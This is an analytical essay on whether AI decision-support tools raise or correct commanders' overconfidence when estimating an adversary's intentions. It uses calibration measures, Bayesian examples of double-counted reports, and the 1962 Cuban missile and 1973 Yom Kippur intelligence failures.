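# Overconfidence When Commanders Use AI to Estimate an Adversary's Intentions

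## Intentions, AI-assisted estimates and calibration

Military intelligence staffs try to tell commanders what an enemy will do next, such as whether troops massing at a border will attack within a week. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and combine the reports that bear on such questions, and some of the software also predicts the enemy's move. This help may make a commander more confident than the evidence justifies. It may also reduce overconfidence, since people are often too sure of themselves without AI. Judging between these possibilities requires some terms from military intelligence and some from the study of forecasting.

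### Capability and intention

An enemy's capability is what it can do, and its intention is what it has decided or is inclined to do. Commanders need to know about both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US joint doctrine expects intelligence staffs to describe the intentions of an adversary's leaders as well as its military capabilities. Frank Stech, in a 1980 report on why intelligence analysis succeeds and fails, also wanted analysts to distinguish intentions from motivations and goals, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation*. The neighbouring state might fear encirclement (its motivation), want a buffer province (its goal), and have three armoured divisions with fuel for ten days (its capability). A commander could know all of this without knowing whether it has decided to cross the border next week.

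Sensors show an adversary's capabilities far more readily than its intentions. A satellite image can reveal tanks, fuel trucks and bridging equipment, and analysts can count them. But the same image could fit an invasion, an exercise, a bluff to win concessions, or a defence against an attack the adversary fears. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence*, a 1997 doctrinal manual that the Corps still lists as current, estimating capabilities is largely a matter of interpreting facts, whereas intentions exist only in the enemy's mind. The enemy commander may be hiding the plan or keeping several options open. If the commander is undecided, there is no decision for sensors to detect. The commander can also change a decision, sometimes in response to what the other side does.

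An enemy's capabilities limit what it can carry out, but it acts on its own view of those capabilities. In 1968, the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong launched the Tet offensive, a nationwide attack that American analysts had not believed they were able to carry out.

Capability is easier to see than intention, so analysts are tempted to infer intention from it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain assessed Nazi Germany and how the United States assessed the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Her book *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) concludes that intelligence organisations inferred intentions largely from the military inventories they knew best, while political leaders gave more weight to vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. The study concerns long-term political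 intentions and leaves open whether the assessments were right. It still suggests a risk for AI, since much of the data that software can process in bulk is about equipment and movement.

### What AI contributes to an estimate

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from different sources, such as images, intercepts and informants, into one assessment. The 2013 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 2-0*, a US manual on joint intelligence that a new edition replaced in 2022, describes a case where this did not happen. On 1 January 1945 the German air force attacked Allied aircraft on airfields in Belgium and destroyed several hundred. The intelligence staff of the 12th Army Group realised afterwards that it had held enough information to give warning. Intercepts had shown that an "Operation Bodenplatte" was coming, but the specialist who handled them did not know what it was. The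 same headquarters also held the interrogation report of a former Luftwaffe clerk, who had described Bodenplatte as a plan to use low-flying aircraft in large numbers. Combining the two would have revealed the enemy's intention, because the enemy had already made its decision and someone had talked about it. Fusion helps less when no source has access to the enemy's plans.

Commanders usually use AI through a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets and rank courses of action, which are the different plans a force could follow. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that officials and vendors have proposed into situational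 awareness, planning and prediction, and notes that a single product often covers more than one of these categories.

How far a user can check an AI's output depends on the task. An AI that finds objects may mark 200 vehicles at the border as tanks. An analyst can compare the marks with a sharper image, and engineers can retrain the model if it does badly. An AI that summarises may condense 400 reports into a page. It uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and reasons in words. The page may confidently state things that are false, but a reader with time can check it against the reports. An AI that predicts may put the chance of an attack within a week at 90%, and nobody can check that figure against the event until the week is over. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, makes the same distinction,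 arguing that a record of accuracy is a reasonable basis for trusting AI that classifies or summarises, but a much weaker one for trusting AI that predicts enemy intent. In practice, it is easy to miss a prediction in a summary, such as a closing remark that the reported movements are "consistent with preparations for an offensive".

Better software cannot remove all uncertainty about an adversary's intentions. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Probasco and colleagues name "What will the enemy do?" as a question whose uncertainty nobody can fully eliminate. They compare the problem to a fair coin. Many flips will make an observer very sure that the chance of heads is 50%, but will not help predict the next flip. They also contrast war with weather, which forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead, even though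 it follows known physical laws and instruments measure it in great detail. Human plans follow no such laws, and outsiders observe them only through words and actions.

Pfaff goes further, drawing on John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Puzzles have a right answer, which more data and computing power can often bring closer. Mysteries have no objectively correct solution, and Pfaff considers enemy intent one of them. This seems too strong for the commander's question. Whether the troops cross the border within a week will be clear when the week ends, so anyone who kept the forecast can score it. The intention behind the outcome may remain contestable. If no attack comes, the enemy may have been bluffing, or may have meant to attack and then decided against it.

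### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Overconfidence is being more certain of one's judgments than their accuracy justifies.

Suppose an intelligence staff studies ten separate troop build-ups and calls an attack 90% likely in each, but only six attacks follow. Good calibration would have meant about nine, so the staff was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Jeffrey Friedman found a gap of about that size among real officials, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). When researchers have many forecasts at different confidence levels, they group forecasts with similar confidence and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

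The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Each of the six attacks adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the staff's total, and each of the four quiet borders adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and the average over ten forecasts is 0.33.

| Probability given to all ten | Penalty for each of the six attacks | Penalty for each of the four non-attacks | Brier score |
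|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The staff would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Almost all of its penalty comes from the four cases in which it was confident and wrong, because squaring the errors gives large ones disproportionate weight.

If a forecaster gives every case the same probability *f*, and a share *o* of the events happens, the Brier score is the sum of two parts, (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). For the staff this is 0.09 + 0.24. The 0.09 comes from overconfidence and would disappear if the staff said 60% every time. The 0.24 would remain, because the staff would still not have told the six real attacks apart from the four false alarms. They would only be reporting the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind happens, before considering the evidence of the particular case. Their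 forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but of little help to a commander at one border. A forecaster who gave 90% to the six attacks and 10% to the four false alarms would score 0.01. Good calibration is therefore only part of what a commander wants from a forecast, though it is the part that bears on overconfidence.

These measures are hard to apply in war. One outcome proves little, since an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten, and few staffs face enough comparable crises to build up a record. Forecasts of intention also face what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the paradox of warning. Suppose an intelligence officer correctly detects that the enemy means to attack, the commander strengthens the defences, and the enemy sees this and calls off the attack. The forecast is then scored as a miss although the officer read the intention correctly, so a staff whose warnings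 work may look overconfident.

### Where overconfidence can arise

Overconfidence can arise separately in the AI's stated probability, the analyst's wording or the commander's belief. If the evidence at the border supports a 60% chance of attack, for example, any one of these can overstate that chance while the other two reflect it accurately.

A commander can avoid being misled by a badly calibrated AI system if an analyst knows the system's record and corrects for it. Suppose the system shows a 90% chance of attack, but attacks followed only about six in ten of its earlier warnings at that level. An analyst who knows this reports a 60% chance, and the commander believes the report.

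In another case the screen shows 60% and the analyst writes that the enemy "is preparing to attack within the week", which leaves out the uncertainty. A commander who knows this analyst's habits may ask for the number and settle on 60% anyway, but one who doesn't know them will probably settle on a higher figure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned analysts in 2013 against making assessments "appear more definitive than may be warranted by the facts". Software designers make similar choices of wording when they decide how to display a result. Probasco and colleagues prefer a display that reports how often unrest followed in past cases with the same indicators to one that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising". The report of past cases gives readers reason to ask how many cases there were and how closely they resemble the present one, though a hurried reader may take away "90%" from either display.

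A commander may also treat an attack as certain when the AI system and the analyst both clearly state that its probability is 60%. The commander may have spent days wanting to call up the reserves and read the report as permission. General Walter Krueger, who led the US Sixth Army in the Second World War, wrote in 1948 that a commander is entitled to the intelligence officer's view of what the enemy will most likely do, and is free to accept or reject it. A commander with that freedom can also be more confident in the estimate than the officer was.

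Researchers need different methods to measure the calibration of a model, an analyst and a commander. They can score a model's logged probabilities directly against outcomes. They must first convert an analyst's verbal estimates into numbers. A commander's belief usually goes unrecorded unless someone asks for it at the time, so a model's good calibration score is little evidence that the commander using it is well calibrated.

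### Two ways of misjudging a machine

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe it as a human tendency to trust, accept and follow what a computer generates. But following a machine is sensible if its forecasts are better than the commander's. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it would have improved the decision.

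Algorithm aversion and automation bias are both distinct from overconfidence, but they can affect how confident a commander is. Algorithm aversion can keep a commander overconfident, as when one who is 90% sure of an attack dismisses a well-founded estimate of 60% from the software. Automation bias can even make a commander too hesitant. If an informant in the enemy's headquarters has seen the order to attack, but the software lacks that report and still shows 50%, a commander who defers to the software will be less sure than the evidence warrants.

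### Does AI add to overconfidence or correct it?

AI may add to commanders' overconfidence about an adversary's intentions. CSET, in work on how AI might escalate a crisis, observes that decision makers want AI to reduce their uncertainty about those intentions, but that poorly trained systems could instead give them bad information. A precise percentage may look like a measurement even when little evidence supports it. Erskine and Miller add that language models imitate deliberation so well that leaders may mistake their output for reasoned judgment and defer to it more. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking a system that seldom fails.

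The opposing argument is that people are already prone to overconfidence, and AI could help correct it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a US government board complained in 1945 that intelligence officers who had committed themselves to a guess about enemy intentions then looked for evidence to support it and played down the rest. Software can show such an officer the base rate, the reports that do not fit the guess, or other courses of action open to the enemy. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a US research programme meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. A machine's errors may also be easier to correct than a general's. If attacks follow only 60% of the warnings to which a system assigns a 90% probability, engineers can adjust the figure it displays, provided they have enough past cases.

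Both hypotheses can hold in different settings, and the right comparison is with the same commander working without AI. If the evidence at a border again supports 60%, a commander who begins at 90%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles at 80% is still overconfident, but less so than before, even though the AI was overconfident too. A commander who begins at 60%, sees an estimate of 90% and settles at 75% has become overconfident. AI can also make a commander both more accurate and more overconfident. If it raises the share of correct judgments from 60% to 70% while average confidence climbs from 75% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 15 points to 25. An experiment that records only whether people made better decisions would show the improvement but not the wider gap.

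## Why more data can raise confidence faster than accuracy

New information justifies more confidence in a forecast only when it helps distinguish one outcome from another. A thousand more images of tanks at a border don't help if an army preparing to invade would look the same as one on exercise. The extra images may still make a commander more confident, and fusion software may assign a higher probability because of them. Theorists have offered several explanations for this, most of which predate current software. Each relies on assumptions that hold only for some systems and some enemies.

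### Reports that share a source

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how far a report should move a forecast. Suppose that attacks follow 10% of build-ups like the one at the border, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 9. Analysts then receive a type of report that appears before 80% of attacks and during 20% of build-ups that don't lead to one. The report is four times as likely if an attack is coming, so it multiplies the odds by four. They become 4 to 9, and the chance of attack rises to 4/13, or 31%.

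Two more reports of the same strength arrive. If all three are independent, each multiplies the odds by four, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 88%. If all three repeat one informant's account, the later two add no information, and the probability should stay at 31%, where it was after the first report.

| Reports received | Chance of attack if they are independent | Chance of attack if they repeat one source |
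|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |

A system that counted the repeats as separate evidence would give an 88% chance of attack in cases where attacks follow 31% of the time. Its Brier score in those cases would be 0.54 (lower is better), more than twice the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%.

Even a small chance that the reports share a source greatly lowers the probability of an attack. If there is a 10% chance, whether or not an attack is coming, that all three have one origin, the probability falls from 88% to 69%. If that chance is 50%, the probability falls to 41%. The drop is large because, when no attack is coming, three independent reports are all wrong in only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases, whereas three reports that repeat one informant are all wrong in 20%.

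Software that combines intelligence reports can hide the fact that several of them came from the same source. For example, an informant may talk to an allied intelligence service, which sends one summary to the army and a differently worded one to the navy, while a journalist hears the same story from the same person. The three documents have different dates, formats and phrasing, so a search for duplicate text will not match them. A language model that condenses them may write that "three reports indicate" an offensive, without showing the reader where the reports came from. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, observe that surveillance and command systems produce masses of data whose metadata, the details of where and how each item arose, are often missing or misleading. They do not discuss double counting, but software has little information for detecting it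 without those details.

Separate pieces of evidence may also depend on the same machine or assumption. If one image classifier mistakes decoys for tanks, it may do so in photographs from three different satellites. An AI forecast may be included in a written assessment that is later fed back into the system as new evidence. People make a similar mistake. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a study of how states misread one another, Jervis (1968) pointed out that observers interpret each event through the theory they already hold, so a series of events gives that theory less independent support than they think.

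Recording each report's original source would expose many of these repeats. Each report could carry a code for that source, which would have to be kept in every summary and translation. The software could then count each source once. Where it is unclear whether reports share a source, the software could calculate the forecast under both assumptions and show the commander "31% to 88%, depending on whether these reports share a source". Intelligence services often conceal their informants even from allies, so it may be possible to trace a report only to the service that passed it on. However, a code can show that two reports have the same source without naming anyone.

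The best reply to the double-counting argument is that human staffs also count sources twice, and a tired officer with 400 reports may do so more often than a program would. Automation therefore worsens the problem only if it misses shared origins that people would have noticed. Engineers could test this by planting known repeats in a file of old reports and comparing the software's forecasts with those of analysts who read the same file. Merging reports too readily also causes errors. Treating three independent reports as one gives an estimate of 31% where 88% is correct.

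### More information, same accuracy

Independent information can also raise confidence without improving accuracy if the reader bases the judgment on a few items and ignores the rest. The psychologist Paul Slovic tested this on horse-race handicappers in 1973. Richards Heuer describes the design in *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), his collection of papers for CIA analysts. He uses the result to question the assumption that analysts mainly need more information.

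Slovic showed eight experienced handicappers a list of 88 variables from a typical past-performance chart, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the days since the horse's last race. Each handicapper picked the five variables he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. Slovic gave them real data on 40 past races, with the horses' names removed. They predicted the top five finishers in each race four times, first with five variables and then with 10, 20 and 40, and each time stated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

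The eight handicappers' average accuracy was the same at every level of information. As they received more data, two improved, three got worse and three did not change, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well with five variables, but they became overconfident with more.

Stuart Oskamp found the same pattern in 1965 among 32 psychologists. They read a case file on one person's life in four parts and answered 25 questions of the same kind after each part. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved.

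According to Heuer, most of the extra information analysts receive either adds detail on factors they are already considering or concerns factors that have little influence on the outcome. It raises their confidence because the conclusion seems to rest on so much material. Accuracy improves when an analyst learns the true value of a factor that matters, or finds that the whole picture of how the factors fit together is wrong. A fiftieth photograph of the same trucks at the border only adds detail. An analyst who hears that the enemy has called up its reserves has learned about a factor that matters, and discovering that the enemy's leaders believe they will be weaker next year may change the whole picture.

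Experts also misjudge how much of their information they use. The CIA chapter cites at least eight studies in which researchers fitted a statistical model to experts' decisions and compared it with the experts' own accounts of how they decided. The models always described the decisions more accurately. The experts relied on a few variables but believed they were weighing many, which would help explain why a longer list of variables made the handicappers more confident.

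These findings may only partly apply to a commander using AI. Slovic's study was small and unpublished, though Oskamp's larger study supports the same conclusion. A greater difficulty is that the handicappers chose their variables in order of usefulness, so by their own ranking each addition was less useful than those they already had. Intelligence does not arrive from most to least useful, and an intercepted attack order might come last and outweigh everything before it. Heuer accepted that extra information sometimes improves analysis and that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

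Unlike a handicapper, a statistical model can weigh 40 variables consistently, and with results from thousands of races it may learn which ones matter. But no army has thousands of comparable border crises to learn from. A model trained on only a few dozen can easily fit coincidences in past crises that will not recur. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) includes this problem, called overfitting, among the risks of using AI for military planning.

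The handicappers read the data themselves, whereas a commander may see only a one-paragraph forecast and a note that it draws on 40,000 reports. The note might raise confidence as much as reading the reports would, or less. An experimenter could test this cheaply by giving officers the same forecast, varying the number of reports it is said to draw on, and asking how sure they are.

Heuer's results apply best where the answer depends on interpretation. He wrote that analysts judging a division's combat readiness share an agreed procedure and mostly need complete data, but that they have no such agreed method for political questions. Enemy intentions are usually closer to the political questions. Heuer therefore objected to the common comparison of intelligence to a mosaic that becomes clear once enough pieces are in place. He wrote that many pieces fit several pictures, and that analysts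 tend to form the picture first and then select the pieces.

### An adversary that deceives, bluffs or has not decided

Unlike a racehorse, an enemy commander often has an interest in misleading whoever is trying to predict the outcome. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), the intelligence scholar Richard Betts likened the work of soldiers and intelligence officers to Kriegspiel, a version of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces or moves. Jervis argued that accurate clues to another state's intentions come mixed with noise and deception, and that the evidence nearly always permits more than one reading. The view that later proves wrong may even have had more evidence behind it at the time. Jervis thought that Churchill had fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs about Hitler, just as Chamberlain had, and that Churchill's beliefs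 simply happened to be correct. If so, reading the same material more diligently would not have shown which man was right.

The political scientist James Fearon showed why listening to an adversary may not help. Suppose state A is deciding how much disputed land to seize, and state B will then either accept the loss or fight. A does not know how much B fears a war. B wants A to take as little as possible whether or not it would fight, so it has reason to make the same threat in both cases. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) proves that when B loses nothing by making such statements, A learns nothing from them and makes the same demand whatever B says, unless A is choosing at random. In the terms of the border example, each statement multiplies the odds by one, so the correct forecast would stay the same even if a language model read ten thousand such speeches.

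Observers learn more from expensive or politically risky actions, because a state that did not intend to fight would be less willing to take them. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that a leader would suffer at home for breaking. Sensors and software are good at detecting the first two. But a state may mobilise to win a concession without a war, so mobilisation is stronger evidence that it is willing to fight than that it has decided to attack.

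Fearon's argument explains uncertainty but not overconfidence. The leaders in his model are rational and know that the other side has information they lack, so they should distrust their own estimates. In July 1914, one of his cases, German leaders discounted Russia's warnings because they knew Russia had reason to issue them even as a bluff. This was reasonable, but it gave them no reason to be sure that Russia would stay out. A person or program becomes overconfident by treating evidence that an adversary could have manipulated as if no one had manipulated it.

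In the border example, suppose the enemy learns which signs the software looks for and stages them often enough that the report appears in 60% of false alarms instead of 20%. The report still appears before 80% of attacks, so it now multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.33 and should raise the forecast from 10% to 13%. Software trained on earlier build-ups would raise it to 31%. If three separate sensors recorded the same staged columns, the software might raise it to 88%. A record of where each report came from would not reveal the error, because the sensors really are separate.

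Concealment can make a commander overconfident that no attack is coming. By the original figures, the absence of a report lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to 3%. But if the enemy has become so good at hiding its preparations that a report appears before only 20% of attacks, a report is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. Its absence then leaves the chance at 10%, while software still using the original figures would show 3%.

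Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that AI itself is making this worse by letting states produce false information and faked recordings in bulk. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy facing a good prediction system to change the problem the system was built to solve. Gallitelli adds that predictions based on past behaviour cannot show when an adversary will act unconventionally.

Fusion may also make deception harder, which is the strongest argument on the other side. An enemy can fool one satellite with dummy tanks, but to fool a staff that compares images with radio traffic, fuel deliveries and soldiers' telephone calls, it must fake them all consistently. Software can check such details for inconsistencies far faster than people can. Fusion is therefore more likely to help if its designers use the extra sources to look for contradictions, rather than only to add up support.

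Even if nobody is lying, some uncertainty remains because, as Jervis noted, a government may not know what it will do. He also proposed that observers see other states as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. A commander may read unrelated movements by three units as one plan. Software could encourage this mistake if it has to divide 100% probability among several enemy courses of action, with no option for the enemy not having chosen one. Designers could add that option, but they would still need a way to estimate its probability.

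Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* that ambiguous evidence and ambivalent judgment rule out certainty, and that reforms meant to prevent failures decay. He attributed major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, and less to analysts missing relevant data. Leaders often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. This should lower expectations of both the benefit and the harm from AI, since a better forecast may not change a leader's mind, and leaders may be misled by something other than a worse one.

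Betts's argument does not imply that overconfidence is inevitable. If a well-calibrated staff gives a 30% chance of attack in each of ten crises, about three attacks will follow, and each may look like a failure afterwards. If surprise can never be eliminated, that is a reason to state uncertainty honestly, but it does not show how often surprise must happen.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) draw on economics and divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as the chance of an attack. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which makes reliable data and clear judgment more valuable because they are used with it, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb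 and Lindsay warn that both may be lacking in war.

They sort military tasks by these two conditions. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can do much of it. Targeting may have a clear goal but poor data, and automating it then risks hitting the wrong people. They expect people to do better than machines at strategy and command, where data is sparse and judgments are difficult. They see intelligence as having plentiful data but difficult judgments, so they recommend that people and machines work on it together, with people putting much effort into guiding and checking the machine.

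A staff estimating an enemy's intentions may have 40,000 reports on the present build-up but know the outcomes of only a dozen comparable ones. The reports push the forecast towards 0 or 100%, but checking how often forecasts at that level come true requires past outcomes. Better sensors and faster data fusion mostly add reports, while the number of known outcomes grows only when another comparable crisis occurs. This imbalance is perhaps the most general reason to expect AI to raise confidence faster than accuracy, even when nobody is careless or deceitful.

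A prediction made from poor data need not be overconfident, though. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI predictions get worse where data are sparse, biased or manipulated. A system could respond by staying close to the 10% base rate, which would make it uninformative but well calibrated. A system is dangerous when its stated confidence stays high even as the present case grows less like the cases it learned from. Developers can check for this by testing the system on adversaries or regions left out of its training.

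Separating prediction from judgment also removes one motive for exaggeration. Suppose a needless alert does one unit of harm, and an attack on unprepared troops does ten units of harm that an alert would have prevented. The commander should order the alert whenever the chance of attack is above 10%. At 31%, the alert is right even though an attack will probably not come. A commander who thinks only a firm belief in the attack could justify the order has a reason to exaggerate the 31%. Jervis similarly argued that correcting the error might not serve leaders who overrate other states' hostility, because trusting an aggressor can do more harm than suspecting a peaceful state. That is a reason to act cautiously, but it does not change the probability that the other state is hostile.

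If engineers tune a warning system to miss as few attacks as possible, it may show high figures even when the evidence is weak. A user who does not know about the tuning will mistake those figures for the probability of an attack, when they also reflect a preference for false alarms over missed attacks.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument does not settle whether AI or people forecast better. Sparse data and deception impair human forecasts too, and Heuer noted that analysts seldom get systematic feedback on theirs. Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind AI that classifies and forecasts. Language models can now recommend a course of action and give reasons for it, which is closer to what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, but someone still has to decide how bad a false alarm would be.

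### How a machine could reduce overconfidence

The case for AI starts from the human weaknesses that Jervis and Heuer described. Jervis thought decision-makers would fit contradictory evidence into their existing theories more easily if it arrived bit by bit, because each item seems small enough to explain away. He expected people to change their minds when they saw the evidence all at once. Software could make that possible by keeping every report a staff had explained away over a month and showing the reports together.

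A machine can also handle more hypotheses. Jervis wanted leaders to have devil's advocates, people assigned to argue for unpopular views, and to write down in advance what evidence would count against their own views. He admitted that this takes resources from other work and causes dissension. A language model can take one file and produce arguments within minutes that the adversary is planning an attack, bluffing or running an exercise, without requiring colleagues to argue with each other. But these arguments may all share the model's blind spots. Brenner expects competing AI systems to disagree, and thinks surprise would become more likely if those within one government agreed.

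Base rates can matter even more than double counting. A person who ignores the 10% base rate and starts at 50% will reach 80% after a single report from the border, when the right answer is 31%. Software can apply the base rate every time, but someone has to choose which past cases are comparable, and an unprecedented move has none. Brenner recounts that before the Cuban missile crisis, CIA analysts lacked recent photographs and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like that. A forecast that starts at zero stays at zero however many reports arrive, because each report multiplies the odds. If it starts at 1%, three independent reports of the usual strength raise it to 39%.

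The people who choose a machine's sources, phrase its questions and decide which answers go to the commander have superiors to please and promotions to lose, even though the machine does not. Jervis suspected that devil's advocates would be more effective if they believed their case and had a stake in it. A commander may find it easy to ignore a program that argues every side on request. Betts listed devil's advocacy among the remedies that solve old problems but create new ones.

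Researchers can test most of these claims. They can ask analysts and software to forecast the same future events, with and without a base rate, and compare their Brier scores. They can give half of a group of analysts machine-written alternatives and see whether confidence moves closer to accuracy, a stricter test than whether it falls. To test whether rank affects the software's forecasts, they can tell it that the general expects an attack, then that the general does not, and compare the results. They can also compare how often staffs pass on an unwelcome forecast from a machine and from a junior officer.

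Betts's claim that failures are inevitable is much harder to test, because any period without one could be luck. To find out whether an enemy had made up its mind by the day of a forecast, researchers usually have to wait for captured documents, memoirs or the opening of archives.

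## Past failures to read an enemy's intentions

The documents and testimony needed to judge a forecast of an enemy's intentions are now public for several crises. They show what the intelligence staff had collected, which assumption guided its interpretation, and how confident it said it was. They also give some idea of whether combining the reports better would have changed the estimate, or whether the staff would have interpreted any combination to fit what it already believed.

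### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies approved SNIE 85-3-62, a special estimate on Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba. According to the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which contains the estimate's conclusions, the agencies believed that Moscow was arming Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They believed that basing medium-range ballistic missiles there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The first of those missiles had probably reached Cuba a few days before the agencies approved the estimate.

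The agencies had plenty of material. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal post-mortem for the agency's director, describes reports on Soviet shipping, intercepted communications and photographs from U-2 spy planes, which showed anti-aircraft missile sites on 29 August and 5 September. Agents and refugees supplied more than 800 reports in September alone. But the CIA's files also held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all false or mistaken. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a run of identical results, would give the next such report a (0 + 1)/(211 + 2) chance of being true, or about 0.5%. Those reports predated the arrival of ballistic missiles in Cuba in the summer of 1962, so software trained on them would have been as dismissive as the analysts were.

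The board that drafted the estimate assumed that Soviet leaders were cautious. Kent (1964), who had led the board, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. Moscow had avoided great risks in earlier Cold War crises, and the board thought Soviet leaders must know how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent admitted that the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". They had considered the missile hypothesis and rejected it because it implied a Soviet blunder.

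In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) found no sign that anyone had tested the belief that Moscow understood American anger over Castro. According to Smith, Khrushchev did fear a US invasion, as the analysts supposed in their estimate, but they missed his calculation that missiles would prevent one once they were operational.

The analysts gave no numerical probability. Kent later described the judgment as "highly unlikely", and Lehman found that no agency had dissented. The one recorded objection came from the CIA's director, John McCone, then on holiday on the French Riviera. In a cable of 10 September he argued that such extensive and costly air defences might be there to hide something, such as ballistic missiles that would arrive later. He had no secret evidence for this, but he started from a different idea of what the air defences were for.

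Combining intelligence reports better could have helped only after the estimate was finished. On 12 September an observer in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas, and on 17 September another observer saw a convoy moving towards San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. Their reports reached analysts on about 21 and 27 September. The analysts concluded that both observers had probably seen the same convoy, and by 3 October they had asked for photographs of the area.

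The photographs were not taken until 14 October. Officials had worried about losing another U-2, so they routed the September flights away from the known anti-aircraft sites. Bad weather then delayed those flights on 20 of 26 days. The analysts did not know that the flights avoided the region they were asking about. They also needed special approval to publish anything on offensive missiles. Lehman judged that without this restriction the president might have heard of suspicious activity slightly more than a week earlier. Software that matched the convoy reports immediately would have saved little of that time, because the analysts had matched them within days.

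Lehman thought the agencies had undervalued some evidence they held by 19 September. Soviet deliveries were arriving much faster than in earlier aid programmes, and Soviet crews were very probably manning the new sites. A computer program that compared Soviet military aid to Cuba with past aid to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia could have flagged both differences. Those differences would have shown that the old pattern no longer applied, but not that missiles were coming.

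### Israel in October 1973

Israeli intelligence had much stronger warning signs in 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, starting a war that killed 2,656 Israelis, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. A government-appointed commission of inquiry led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat found in its interim report (Agranat Commission, 1974) that the research department of Military Intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before the war and had seen larger enemy deployments along both fronts than ever before.

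The department interpreted all this through what Israelis call the "Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Since Egypt lacked the aircraft, the department concluded that neither country would attack. This reasoning was valid, but it depended on Egypt's leaders actually waiting for aircraft. The department explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like earlier ones and the Syrian deployment as defensive. It did not re-examine its premise about Egypt despite the unusual size of both deployments, and the commission judged that this premise had become obsolete.

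On 5 October, the day before the attack, the department still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, the director of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, cited new intelligence and announced that war would begin at 6 p.m. that day, but it began at 2 p.m.

The commission also found that Israeli intelligence had been overconfident about its own ability to give warning. Zeira had assured the army that he could always warn it early enough to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The army relied on this so fully that it had no detailed plan for stopping a full attack on both fronts with regular troops alone. A commander could place the same trust in surveillance software that has not yet missed a mobilisation.

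Confidence also limited what intelligence Israel collected. Zeira had other means of collection that might have revealed important information, but in the commission's view he failed to use them because he trusted the existing assessment. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that superiors reprimanded an intelligence officer who had warned of a Syrian attack. Zvi Zamir, then head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, testified that important information never reached Prime Minister Golda Meir. Israel National News reported that officials were still debating whether they faced a war or an exercise and did not want to give her an incomplete report.

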